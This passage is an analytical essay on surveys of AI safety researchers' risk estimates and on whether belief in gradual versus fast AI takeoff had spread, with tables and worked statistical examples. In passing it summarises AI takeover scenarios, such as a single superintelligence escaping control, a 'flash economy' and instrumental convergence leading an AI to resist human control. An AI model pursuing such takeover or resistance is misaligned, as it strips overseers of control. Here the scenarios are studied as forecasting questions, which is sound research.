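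A commenter replied that 2008 was too long ago to count and that machine-learning researchers reason very differently from people in effective altruism, which left only the scenario survey as a serious counterexample. The reply is reasonable, but the scenario survey is a strong counterexample. Its median matched that of the seven named estimates in the table above, even though its question covered war and misuse and most of the named estimates did not. If researchers had been hiding much higher numbers, the typical answer in a survey that published no names should have shown some sign of it. Some respondents did give much higher numbers, but so did Armstrong and Shlegeris in public.

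After Bensinger's results came out, Ryan Carey suggested reasons why both sides of this debate could be wrong. A group of public estimates sat at around 3%, while the safety researchers were at around 30%. He argued that publishing a low number protects the reputation of a person or organisation, whereas the safety researchers had joined their field because they were severely worried. He added that progress in deep learning had made people more concerned over the previous five to 15 years, so some older estimates may have been low simply because of their age.

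### Colleagues who listen to one another

The commenter who defended the reticence argument also suggested that the scenario survey's figures were low because the survey went to a broader group, and people with less expertise tend to adopt what they take to be the expert consensus. If experts give cautious numbers in public, others may sincerely come to believe those numbers and repeat them in an anonymous survey. Anonymity would not change their answers, because they would have nothing to hide. This could reconcile the reticence argument with the low figures, but it also makes the argument very difficult to test, since both high and low anonymous answers would be compatible with it.

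Deference also affects how much evidence a group's answers provide. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen each other's numbers or talked at length. The respondents to both surveys came from an even smaller circle. Averaging 44 independent estimates partly cancels out their errors, but it would not remove errors that all 44 people picked up from the same three colleagues.

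Statisticians can express this as the number of independent people whose average would be equally reliable. For *n* people whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, and who are otherwise equally reliable, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between respondents to the risk survey were 0.1, the average of all 44 would be about as reliable as that of eight independent people. If it were 0.5, the average would be about as reliable as that of two, even with a thousand respondents. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero among colleagues who read the same few authors.

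Whether respondents borrowed their beliefs from others matters only to someone who wants to learn how large the risk is, and not to someone who wants to know what researchers believe, since respondents do hold the beliefs they borrowed.

A reader of Bensinger's results, struck by how widely the answers varied, suggested asking people for two numbers in future: their own view, based only on the arguments as they see them, and their view after taking everyone else's opinion into account. The reader expected the second set of answers to be closer together. Suppose three researchers' own views are 5%, 20% and 80%. If each moves halfway towards the group's average of 35%, they will report 20%, 27.5% and 57.5%. The average stays the same, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers falls from 75 percentage points to 37.5. A survey that collected only the second set would therefore make the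 researchers' own views seem much closer than they are.

Bensinger's questions did not specify whether respondents should give their views before or after updating on other people's, so his results may mix the two. Shah had described his 5% in the database as his opinion before updating. Aird said that his 4% answer to Bensinger's question about too little research was his view after considering others'. In a comment on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, he explained why it was still well below what he expected from the respondents, who he thought knew far more about the subject than he did. He expected MIRI to have too much weight in the sample, and he also deferred partly to people who did not specialise in long-term AI risk. His adjustment therefore depended on whose views he took into account, which a survey could also ask about.

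An established way to collect both numbers is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* recommends that researchers in the field use it and similar methods more often, and criticizes their continued reliance on badly executed estimates when better ones exist. Bensinger suggested a simple version, in which the same people would take his survey again after looking at the first results. He thought their answers might move closer together.

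## Did the surveys show that belief in gradual takeoff had spread?

The surveys did not show that belief in gradual takeoff had spread, although the scenario survey gives some reason to think that most of its respondents leaned that way. Neither survey's published results include a probability of fast or gradual takeoff, so readers have to infer respondents' views on speed from their answers about catastrophes. To conclude that the belief had spread, they would also need to know how common it had been before.

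### What the questions covered

Bensinger's form didn't ask about takeoff. It had two questions about the size of the risk, a box for comments, a box for the respondent's employer and two tick-boxes for the kind of research the person had done. Bensinger suspected that the field had shifted since 2017, but he was explaining why fewer researchers than he had predicted gave high estimates of the risk, not describing a change in views about takeoff speed.

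A few respondents revealed how they pictured takeoff in the comments that Bensinger collected in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. The person who gave the highest estimates, 98% and 96%, expected "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips", which sounds like a fast takeoff. Another respondent, who gave 50% to both questions, imagined a series of steps in which AI becomes a cheap substitute for clever humans, governments use it to multiply their researchers, and science speeds up until new technology changes how people live. A third mentioned the "production web", a scenario in which automated companies gradually use up the resources that humans need to survive. Both fast and gradual views of takeoff therefore had supporters in May 2021, but most comments were about other matters, so they don't show how many respondents held each view.

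The scenario survey was more relevant, because one of its five scenarios involves a fast takeoff and one of its questions was about changes of mind. But respondents gave probabilities for whole scenarios, each of which combines a view about takeoff speed with several other assumptions.

The surveys could easily have asked about takeoff more directly. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader described a separate survey, then in preparation, that would treat takeoff as one "dimension" of the future, with options such as fast, slow and moderate. Respondents could judge how likely each option was without deciding whether the takeoff would end in catastrophe or how many AI systems would be involved.

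### Sorting the scenarios by speed

The best indirect argument that a majority believed in gradual takeoff relies on work that Clarke and Martin did after the survey. They compared seven stories of AI takeover by speed, by whether one system or many take control, and by how the systems come to have the wrong goals. They called a story fast if AI abilities jump within a very short period, and slow if they improve incrementally. By these definitions, "Superintelligence" is fast and both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like* are slow.

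Respondents gave "Superintelligence" a mean conditional probability of 16%, part 2 16% and part 1 18%. Parts 1 and 2, the two slow scenarios, therefore received 34 of the 50 percentage points given to these takeovers, or about two thirds. Most public discussion had for years been about the fast scenario, so this result could be read as a sign that the field had moved towards expecting a gradual takeoff.

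Clarke and Martin sorted the scenarios themselves, but respondents may have understood them differently. The descriptions in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* mention speed only for "Superintelligence", in which the AI "quickly" becomes capable of dominating the world. Even "quickly" is ambiguous, because a takeoff without a sudden jump can still take only a couple of years.

The description of "Superintelligence" also requires a single AI system with hostile goals. The number of systems and the speed of takeoff can vary separately, as Clarke and Martin's own examples show:

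| | One system takes over | Many systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | "Superintelligence" | "Flash economy" |
| **No sudden jump** | "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage" | Both parts of *What failure looks like* |

In the "flash economy", a breakthrough makes several AI systems superintelligent within months. They divide the Earth and space among themselves to avoid fighting, and each runs much of an industry, aiming to produce as much as possible. People enjoy free housing and food in the first year and depend completely on the machines by the second. The machines eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen. A researcher who expected this would have believed in a fast takeoff, but "Superintelligence" would not have been an accurate answer because no single system takes over. The scenario fits part 1 better, since the systems pursue something easy to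 measure. Clarke and Martin would then have counted this researcher as a gradualist.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a gradual takeoff can match the description of "Superintelligence" almost word for word. In the soft-takeoff story, AI progress is much faster than today but contains no jump. One system buys more computing hardware than its rivals and spends more of its effort on improving itself, until it can defeat everyone else. The story differs from the classic one mainly in that AI has already transformed the world before the takeover, and the questionnaire's description left out what the world would look like beforehand.

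Part 2 is not clearly tied to a gradual takeoff either. Clarke and Martin cited Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI as a fuller account of Part 2. In the discussion of their post, Carlsmith replied that he had meant his analysis to apply to both fast and slow takeoffs.

A small number of such cases could change the result. If nine of the 34 points that respondents gave to Christiano's two scenarios were really for fast takeoffs, fast and gradual takeovers would each have 25 points. The reverse mistake would widen the gap, and the published figures do not show which mistake was more common.

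The other half of the probability went to options that don't specify a takeoff speed. War and misuse together had a mean of about 26%, and "other" had 25%. Some of these catastrophes might not involve a takeoff at all. For example, terrorists could use AI that is still well below human level to design a disease. Fast takeoffs would account for about 67% of the total if every catastrophe in this half followed one, and 16% if none did.

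### From catastrophes to takeoffs

Even if Clarke and Martin's sorting matched what respondents had in mind, respondents who thought a takeover would be twice as likely to have come from a gradual takeoff as from a fast one did not necessarily give gradual takeoff a probability of two thirds. Their answers also depended on how dangerous they thought each kind of takeoff was.

The relationship is

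(chance of fast / chance of gradual) × (danger of fast / danger of gradual) = 1/2,

where "danger" is the probability that a takeoff of that kind ends in a takeover. If fast takeoff is four times as dangerous, the odds of fast against gradual must be 1 to 8 to produce this result, so the implied probability of a fast takeoff is one in nine. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Danger of a fast takeoff compared with a gradual one | Odds of fast against gradual | Implied probability of fast takeoff |
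|---|---|---|
| Half as dangerous | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Equally dangerous | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Twice as dangerous | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Four times as dangerous | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Ten times as dangerous | 1 to 20 | 5% |

Someone who considers a fast takeoff as likely as not can give the same answers about catastrophes as someone who nearly rules it out.

Most plausible assumptions still imply that respondents thought gradual takeoff more likely than fast takeoff. A researcher who gave these answers but thought fast takeoff more likely would have to consider it less than half as dangerous as gradual takeoff. Few people would, because a fast takeoff gives developers little chance to learn from mistakes, though someone who worried mainly about reckless competition might reasonably prefer one careful laboratory to leap far ahead of its rivals. If most respondents considered fast takeoff at least as dangerous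 as gradual takeoff, the figures suggest that they gave it a probability of a third or less on average. This is the best evidence in either survey that gradualists were in the majority, but it depends on the sorting being roughly right.

The average also does not show whether the field was divided. It would be 1 to 2 if everyone gave those odds, or if a third of researchers were certain that a takeover would follow a fast takeoff and the rest were certain that it would follow a gradual one. The estimates for "Superintelligence" varied widely, so actual opinion was probably somewhere between these two cases.

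Even a perfect measurement of opinion in August 2020 would not show that opinion had changed. If two thirds of safety researchers leaned towards gradual takeoff then, the share in 2010 might have been a third or the same two thirds. Gradualism was not a new position. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thousands of people followed a 2008 debate on the subject between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution like the agricultural or industrial one, in which people improve various technologies over decades or centuries and each invention makes the next one possible.

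### The 69% who lowered their estimates

Only one published result from either survey is about how respondents' views had changed. In the scenario survey, 69% of respondents reported that they assigned a lower probability to the "Superintelligence" scenario than they had in their first year of working on AI safety or governance.

If each of the 75 respondents had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, the probability of so large a share lowering it would have been less than one in a thousand. The tendency to report a fall is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but respondents could have lowered their estimates for this scenario for several reasons.

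Carlier, Clarke and Schuett pointed out that respondents might have come to see other scenarios as relatively more likely to happen first, without finding fast takeoff any less plausible. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including a 5% chance of "Superintelligence". She then reads about Christiano's scenarios, worries more about war, and raises her estimate of the total risk to 20%. She has not changed her mind about takeoff and still gives "Superintelligence" a 5% chance, but its probability conditional on a catastrophe has fallen from 50% to 25%.

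This example assumes that respondents compared conditional probabilities, as they did in the survey's main questions. The published wording refers only to a "probability estimate", so some may have compared the scenario's overall chance of happening. That chance can also fall for reasons unrelated to takeoff. A researcher might give "Superintelligence" a 10% chance if nothing else destroys civilisation first. If they then decide that an earlier catastrophe has a 20% chance, the overall chance of "Superintelligence" falls to 8%.

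Respondents may also have changed their minds about the scenario's other assumptions. A researcher might start with the following estimates:

- a 40% chance that takeoff is fast
- a 50% chance that a fast takeoff leaves one system far ahead
- a 50% chance that this system has hostile goals and escapes control

Multiplying these gives the scenario a 10% chance. If safety research then goes well and the last figure falls to 25%, the scenario has a 5% chance and the researcher joins the 69%. She would join them even if she had meanwhile become more convinced that takeoff would be fast. With a 50% chance of fast takeoff and the other figures at 50% and 25%, the scenario has a chance of about 6%, down from 10%.

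Someone can also give up one argument for a fast takeoff and keep another. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander gives two reasons why AI might shoot past human level. AI systems slightly cleverer than humans might speed up AI research, or intelligence might rise steeply with computing power, so that $10,000 buys an AI with an IQ of 100 and $50,000 buys one with an IQ of 500. A researcher who stopped believing in runaway self-improvement might lower her estimate but still expect a sudden jump for the second reason.

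Researchers who joined the field before the rival scenarios attracted attention knew one detailed story of an AI catastrophe and probably assigned it a large share of the risk. That share was almost bound to shrink as other people described more ways for things to go wrong.

Many of these people may also have joined the field because they found the story convincing. If so, the survey compared their later views with the views they held when their belief was unusually strong. People who found the story unconvincing at first, but might have come to believe it later, were less likely to enter the field and receive the survey. The estimates of those who did enter would therefore tend to fall even if the evidence never changed.

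All of this depends on respondents remembering their earlier beliefs correctly, which for some meant recalling a vague impression from many years before. Those who saw themselves as consistent may have remembered their old views as closer to their current ones than they were. Others may have exaggerated how naive they used to be. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had no earlier survey of the same people to check these memories against. The starting dates also varied. One respondent's first year might have been 2005 and another's 2019, so the answers do not describe change over any particular period.

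We also don't know how far the estimates fell. Someone who went from 40% to 39% and someone who went from 90% to 5% would both count equally towards the 69%. The summary doesn't separate the remaining 31% into those who raised their estimate and those who left it unchanged.

The result could also miss a real shift in the field. If half of 100 researchers expect a gradual takeoff and another 100 join, 80 of whom expect one, the proportion who expect a gradual takeoff rises from 50% to 65%. A question about changes of mind would not detect this rise, because nobody has changed their mind.

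The 69% is still weak evidence for a shift towards gradualism. If many researchers had stopped expecting a fast takeoff, most would have lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", but many other changes would have had the same effect. Alexander drew the more cautious conclusion that researchers' concerns "have diversified a lot over the past few years". This fits the answers better, because people can worry about more scenarios than before without changing their minds about takeoff.

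### Interviews with five optimists

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that AI would turn out to be safe: Christiano, Davis, Hanson, Shah and Adam Gleave, another AI safety researcher. It asked them about takeoff more directly than the surveys did, and all five seemed to believe that takeoff would not involve a sudden jump.

This is an informal count, but AI Impacts chose these people for their optimism, so it was very likely to find gradualists. The interviewers noticed that their subjects were often optimistic because they expected gradual progress, during which people could fix problems as they found them. Shah gave this as his main reason for optimism.

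Suppose that half of a large field expects a gradual takeoff and half expects a fast one, and that 40% of the gradualists are optimistic about safety, compared with 5% of the others. About 89% of the optimists would then be gradualists, and five optimists picked at random would all be gradualists about 55% of the time. Finding that all five optimists are gradualists is therefore unsurprising even in an evenly divided field.

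In the discussion of *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?* (2019), Shah himself warned against reading too much into the interviews. He pointed out that AI Impacts had sought out people who thought AI would be safe by default, and that anyone who looked for people with the opposite view could find them too.

The interviews also provide little evidence of change. Hanson had already favored gradual takeoff 11 years earlier, and Christiano had published his case for it in 2018. Not all five interviewees worked in AI safety, the field whose opinion had supposedly shifted, because AI Impacts had deliberately included people from outside it. Its interviewers had the impression that MIRI's researchers still expected human-level AI to arrive quickly and perhaps suddenly. Shah and Gleave both said they understood other people's views less well than they would like.

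### Who writes about takeoff in public?

The claim that opinion had shifted predated the scenario survey. In a 2019 forum post, *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*, the pseudonymous writer EarlyVelcro thought that the careers organisation put too much emphasis on AI safety. EarlyVelcro wrote that most researchers seemed to be moving from expecting a fast takeoff to expecting a softer one, in which AI's effects are widely distributed. If those researchers were right, much existing safety work would be less useful, so EarlyVelcro found it strange that organisations had become more confident in its importance.

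One commenter doubted that anyone could know whether belief in gradual takeoff had spread, because researchers' estimates varied widely and a few published arguments for one side could not show how many people agreed with them. The commenter also suspected that researchers who expected a sudden jump, especially one soon, were less willing to discuss it in public. Like people with high estimates of the risk, they might worry about their reputation. They might also have to explain which techniques could produce the jump, which would encourage others to work on them.

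Such reluctance would affect only one side of the debate, and it could greatly distort public writing. Suppose 20 researchers expect a fast takeoff and 20 expect a gradual one. If two people in the first group and ten in the second publish their views, five sixths of the authors will be gradualists.

The commenter called these ideas "mere intuitions and wild speculations" and admitted having had very little contact with established safety researchers. Another participant thought people were more inclined to exaggerate risks than play them down, and that it might even be "cool" among safety researchers to say frightening things, but nobody in the exchange had any figures.

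In at least one clear case, believers in fast takeoff stayed quiet for lack of time, although they had not changed their minds. In 2019 a forum user asked whether anyone had rebutted Christiano's and AI Impacts' arguments for gradual takeoff. The discussion, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, includes a reply from someone at MIRI, who called its staff the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff. The staff had not had time to write a thorough response.

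A lack of published replies can change people's views as well as hide them. Around the same time, another commenter basically accepted the arguments for a continuous takeoff but had not fully adopted the conclusion, because many people still believed in a fast one, and was surprised that no response had appeared in over a year. Ben Garfinkel observed in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that most people who are forming a view about AI risk are inclined to defer to those they respect. If gradualists published more, some of their readers would have become gradualists too. By August 2020, the imbalance in public writing could therefore have caused some of the shift that EarlyVelcro inferred from it.

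Yudkowsky and Christiano, two of the field's best-known thinkers, still disagreed about whether takeoff would be gradual when they debated it in writing in late 2021. Their debate doesn't show how many people held each view, and some may have moved towards Yudkowsky's. One reader complained that both men relied too much on historical comparisons and too little on detailed models of how takeoff would work. The reader's own first attempts at such models had made a fast takeoff seem more likely, though the reader called these attempts very inadequate.

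### A dissenter's estimate from 2025

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimated in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that "probably >95%" of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance thought of large language models as being on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. Byrnes disagreed with them. He expected a small group to discover a quite different kind of AI that would need perhaps 30 person-years of work or less to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, making takeoff extremely sharp. He recalled that such stories had been common a decade or two earlier and wrote that most of his colleagues now found them ridiculous.

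Byrnes's figure is an impression, though he knew the field well and had no obvious motive to exaggerate how isolated he was. In a footnote, he supported it by listing organisations where nearly everyone seemed to hold the majority view, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. He also scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, before finding one that neither concerned today's language models nor assumed that they would develop continuously into superintelligence.

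Twenty posts are too few to establish the 95% figure. Even if only 86% of all posts were of this kind, a random sample of 20 would consist entirely of such posts about one time in twenty. Posts are also a poor guide to what people believe. Someone may study language models because they are the only powerful AI available to experiment on, but privately expect something else to replace them.

More importantly, Byrnes's 95% was his estimate of how many people expected language models to lead to superintelligence, and someone outside that group can still expect a gradual takeoff. One safety researcher who replied to him gave only a 65% chance that language models would be the main route to automating AI research, even assuming that human-level AI arrived before 2035. Yet this researcher expected takeoff to last from six months to a few years, partly because new technologies usually appear first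 in a poor version that developers then improve. The researcher also cited how machine learning had progressed so far, and the view that computing power drives progress, so that developers will first reach each new ability by using a great deal of it.

The same researcher also took fast takeoff more seriously than Byrnes's description of his colleagues would suggest. The researcher gave about a 3% chance to the extreme version, in which a small team with little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. But they gave about a 20% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress at some point before extreme superintelligence, and thought that people in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility. Whether this counts as believing in gradual takeoff depends on the definition of "gradual".

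If Byrnes was even roughly right, gradualism had probably spread by 2025. The scenario survey took place somewhere in the middle of the period he described, and his account does not show how much of the change had happened by then. Some of the evidence that could have persuaded people was the huge investment in AI, most of which arrived after August 2020, when respondents to the survey had already given their answers. The researcher who replied to Byrnes thought this investment, which is expected under a gradual takeoff but not a sudden one, should shift the odds by about two to one toward gradual takeoff. Someone who had considered the two equally likely would then give sudden takeoff 33%, and someone who had been 90% sure of it would still give it 82%.

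## Can these results be joined with earlier and later surveys to show a trend?

Together, the surveys do not show a trend, because none of them repeated an earlier survey of safety researchers. The only series with repeated questions covers machine-learning researchers in general, few of whom work on safety. The median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad outcome from AI at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Answers about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI also hardly changed.

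### Eight surveys from 2008 to 2026

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

Later organisers asked for percentages. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports best guesses about several kinds of disaster from participants at a conference in Oxford. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited responses from people at a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's), members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in AI. AI Impacts wrote to authors of papers at leading AI conferences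 in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed its attendees.

| Date | People asked | Replies | Response rate | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Conference participants | apparently 13 | not published | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
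| 2012–13 | Four groups, mostly AI researchers | 170 | 31% | Existential catastrophe as the long-run result of human-level AI | none | not published (mean 18%) |
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | 352 | 22% | "Extremely bad" long-run result of human-level AI, such as extinction | none | 5% |
| August 2020 | Safety and governance researchers | 75 | 56% | Any existential catastrophe due to AI | none | 10% |
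| May 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | about 38% | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what people intend | none | 30% |
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | none | 5% |
| 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | none | 5% |
| February 2026 | Summit attendees | 59 | not published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

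Respondents to the Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts surveys had to assume that AI would reach human level at some point, so someone who doubts this could answer 5% and still think the actual risk is lower. Müller and Bostrom also counted each reply once for every group the respondent belonged to, so their 170 replies may have come from fewer than 170 people.

People who retell these results often give the number of people invited as the number who replied. Müller and Bostrom invited 550 people and AI Impacts invited 1,634, but Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten (2021) that they had surveyed that many. The median expert in 2016 gave an extremely catastrophic outcome a 5% probability, but Alexander wrote that 5% of the experts had predicted one. If 5% had been sure of a catastrophe and everyone else had ruled it out, the median would have been zero.

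### Why 10%, 30% and 25% are not a trend

The three surveys of people who specialise in the risk suggest that their estimates tripled between August 2020 and May 2021, then fell slightly by 2026. Differences in wording, answer options and respondents can explain much of the increase, and the later decrease is just as hard to interpret.

The 2026 question was about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. It did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics, which Bensinger's question left out. Bensinger's respondents, however, could count losses after 2100, as well as futures in which humans stay in control but achieve far less than they might have.

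Suppose a researcher gives these probabilities to four separate outcomes:

- 15% that AI which does not do what people intended causes extinction or disempowerment before 2100
- 5% that it does so after 2100
- 5% that such AI leaves humans in control but with a drastically worse future
- 5% that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, drives humans extinct before 2100

She would answer 25% to Bensinger's question, by adding the first three probabilities, and 20% to the 2026 question, by adding the first and last. Her answer would fall by five points, as the median did between the two surveys, even though her views had not changed.

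Respondents in 2026 also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought such a future might not be bad. This person could give a high probability in the 2026 survey and a low one in Bensinger's.

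Even if the questions had been identical, the fall in the mean from about 40% in Bensinger's survey to 34% in 2026 could have been due to chance. The standard deviation in 2026 was 24 percentage points. If the answers to Bensinger's survey were about as spread out, random variation alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

The closest match for the 2026 question is from 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom asked about the overall risk of extinction before 2100, from any cause. The median answer was 19%. Both questions had the same deadline and went to people at events about catastrophic risk. The 2026 figure is about a third higher than that 19% but five times the 5% for AI in the table, which comes from the same 2008 survey. Neither comparison is reliable, because so few people answered in 2008 and the 2008 question left out disempowerment.

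The narrow wording in 2008 may not fully explain the low figure for AI. The conference participants' 5% answer would imply a total existential risk from AI above 20% only if they thought that extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 made up less than a quarter of that total. A commenter on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* thought this unlikely, given what researchers in the field tended to focus on at the time.

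### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), one group of researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome.

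The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a loss of control may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine. In the scenario survey and the risk survey, the narrower event also had the higher median. However, the doubling of the median in 2023 overstates the change in opinion. The means were 16% and 19%, and a small change in opinion can move a median a long way when many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

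Opinion can also change without changing the median. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the three AI Impacts surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% in both years. AI Impacts invited authors from four additional conferences and journals in 2023, but this probably did not cause the fall, because authors from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

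Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by another team, in which 524 machine-learning researchers chose among similar outcomes. Its median for the worst outcome was 2%. Adding it to the series would give medians of 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. The medians alone cannot show whether researchers became more optimistic and then changed back, or whether the two teams reached slightly different people.

### The dispute over the 2026 sample

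When the organisers of the 2026 summit published their results, a commenter objected that they had invited people partly because they shared one cluster of views. The commenter called it "EA/Constellation/Trajan House", after effective altruism and two offices, in Berkeley and Oxford, where many people in the cluster have worked. The commenter said the organisers had also recommended memos by some of its most central members, then polled the attendees and presented the results as the view of leaders in AI safety. The commenter guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

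One organiser accepted that the description of the cluster was fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had influenced people so strongly. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted memos proved less popular than others. Many attendees probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though the organiser lacked complete data on this.

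Another participant thought this reply missed the point, because several other groups also care about existential risk. The participant listed people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people around Anthropic. Each group has only a few intellectual leaders, so a survey of many attendees mixes their answers with those of less influential people. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups were "decently" represented.

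The memos are less of a concern for the 25% estimate than for the survey's other results. They argued for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, so they would mainly have affected answers about how to divide resources. The choice of whom to invite could have affected the risk estimate much more. If the cluster makes up 30% of the field and averages 34%, the whole field would average about 21% if everyone else averaged 15%, and about 52% if everyone else averaged 60%. Inviting more people from MIRI would probably have raised the estimate, since respondents who gave MIRI as their affiliation averaged 80% in 2021, but the effect of inviting more people from the other groups is unknown.

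The organisers published only the answers of attendees who had agreed to it, which they acknowledged as a further source of bias. Bensinger's respondents came from six organisations and the 2026 respondents came from a guest list, so even knowing exactly what each group believed would not show how the field's views had changed between the two surveys.

### Surveys that did include takeoff

Müller and Bostrom asked directly about the speed of takeoff. They defined human-level AI as AI that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that such AI would exist at some point, and to estimate the probability that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within 30 years.

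AI Impacts used a similar question in its three surveys, but set both the starting point and the end point higher. The starting point was human-level AI, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The end point was machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", which could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Other respondents estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten.

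| Survey | What would follow human-level AI | Median, within two years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI far better than every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| 2016 | AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 and 2023 | AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |
| 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Dramatically faster technological progress | 20% | 80% |

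A third group judged the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will feed back into further progress, and that this could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, 29% of the 299 respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, and 24% chose "about even chance". Grace and colleagues conclude from the three questions that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered one a substantial possibility.

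The apparent fall from 75% in 2012–13 to 50% in 2016 probably reflects who answered. People at the two AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, and their median for 30 years was 90%. The median was 50% among the most cited AI authors, who are more like the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. On his earlier blog, Alexander welcomed the 2016 survey because it gave less weight to people at futurist conferences (Slate Star Codex, 2017).

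Surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2016 to 2023 asked the same questions about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median probability that it would follow within two years stayed the same, and the median for within 30 years rose. Both should have fallen if researchers had come to expect a longer wait.

Müller and Bostrom read their 10% as a low probability of fast takeoff. This is reasonable if "fast" means within a short time, but the question does not distinguish a sudden jump from rapid, continuous progress. Someone who agreed with Davidson's forecast of a quick takeoff without a jump could give a high probability for two years, while someone who expected AI to stay near human level for a decade and then leap ahead would give a low one.

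### Why machine-learning researchers cannot stand in for safety researchers

Müller and Bostrom's results show how much the answers depend on the group. All four groups answered the same questionnaire within about six months. The most cited authors gave medians of 5% for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 50% within 30 years, while people at the AGI conferences gave 15% and 90%. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 8% among the most cited authors and 24% among people at the AGI conferences.

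Among these surveys, the one of attendees at two AGI conferences may have come closest to measuring safety researchers' views on takeoff. One of the conferences was about the impacts and risks of AGI. But most of the participants did technical work aimed at building AGI rather than making it safe, and Müller and Bostrom did not report surveying them again.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about its social impacts. AI Impacts treats the second figure as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers in its sample. If the share was the same among the 282 people who answered the question about superintelligence, at most about 29 of them worked on safety. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could analyse the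 most engaged respondents separately, but such a small group would give only a rough estimate.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found a similar lack of familiarity. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers have long used this idea to explain why an AI might resist human control. The least concerned experts knew the least about such concepts. Still, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The main results do not include a probability of fast or gradual takeoff.

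The two fields may also disagree about how AI will reach human level. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Byrnes had the impression that more than 95% of people in AI safety saw today's language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. That path could involve more than scaling, but the contrast is still a strong reason not to use one group's views to fill a gap in what we know about the other's.

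### What researchers worry about most

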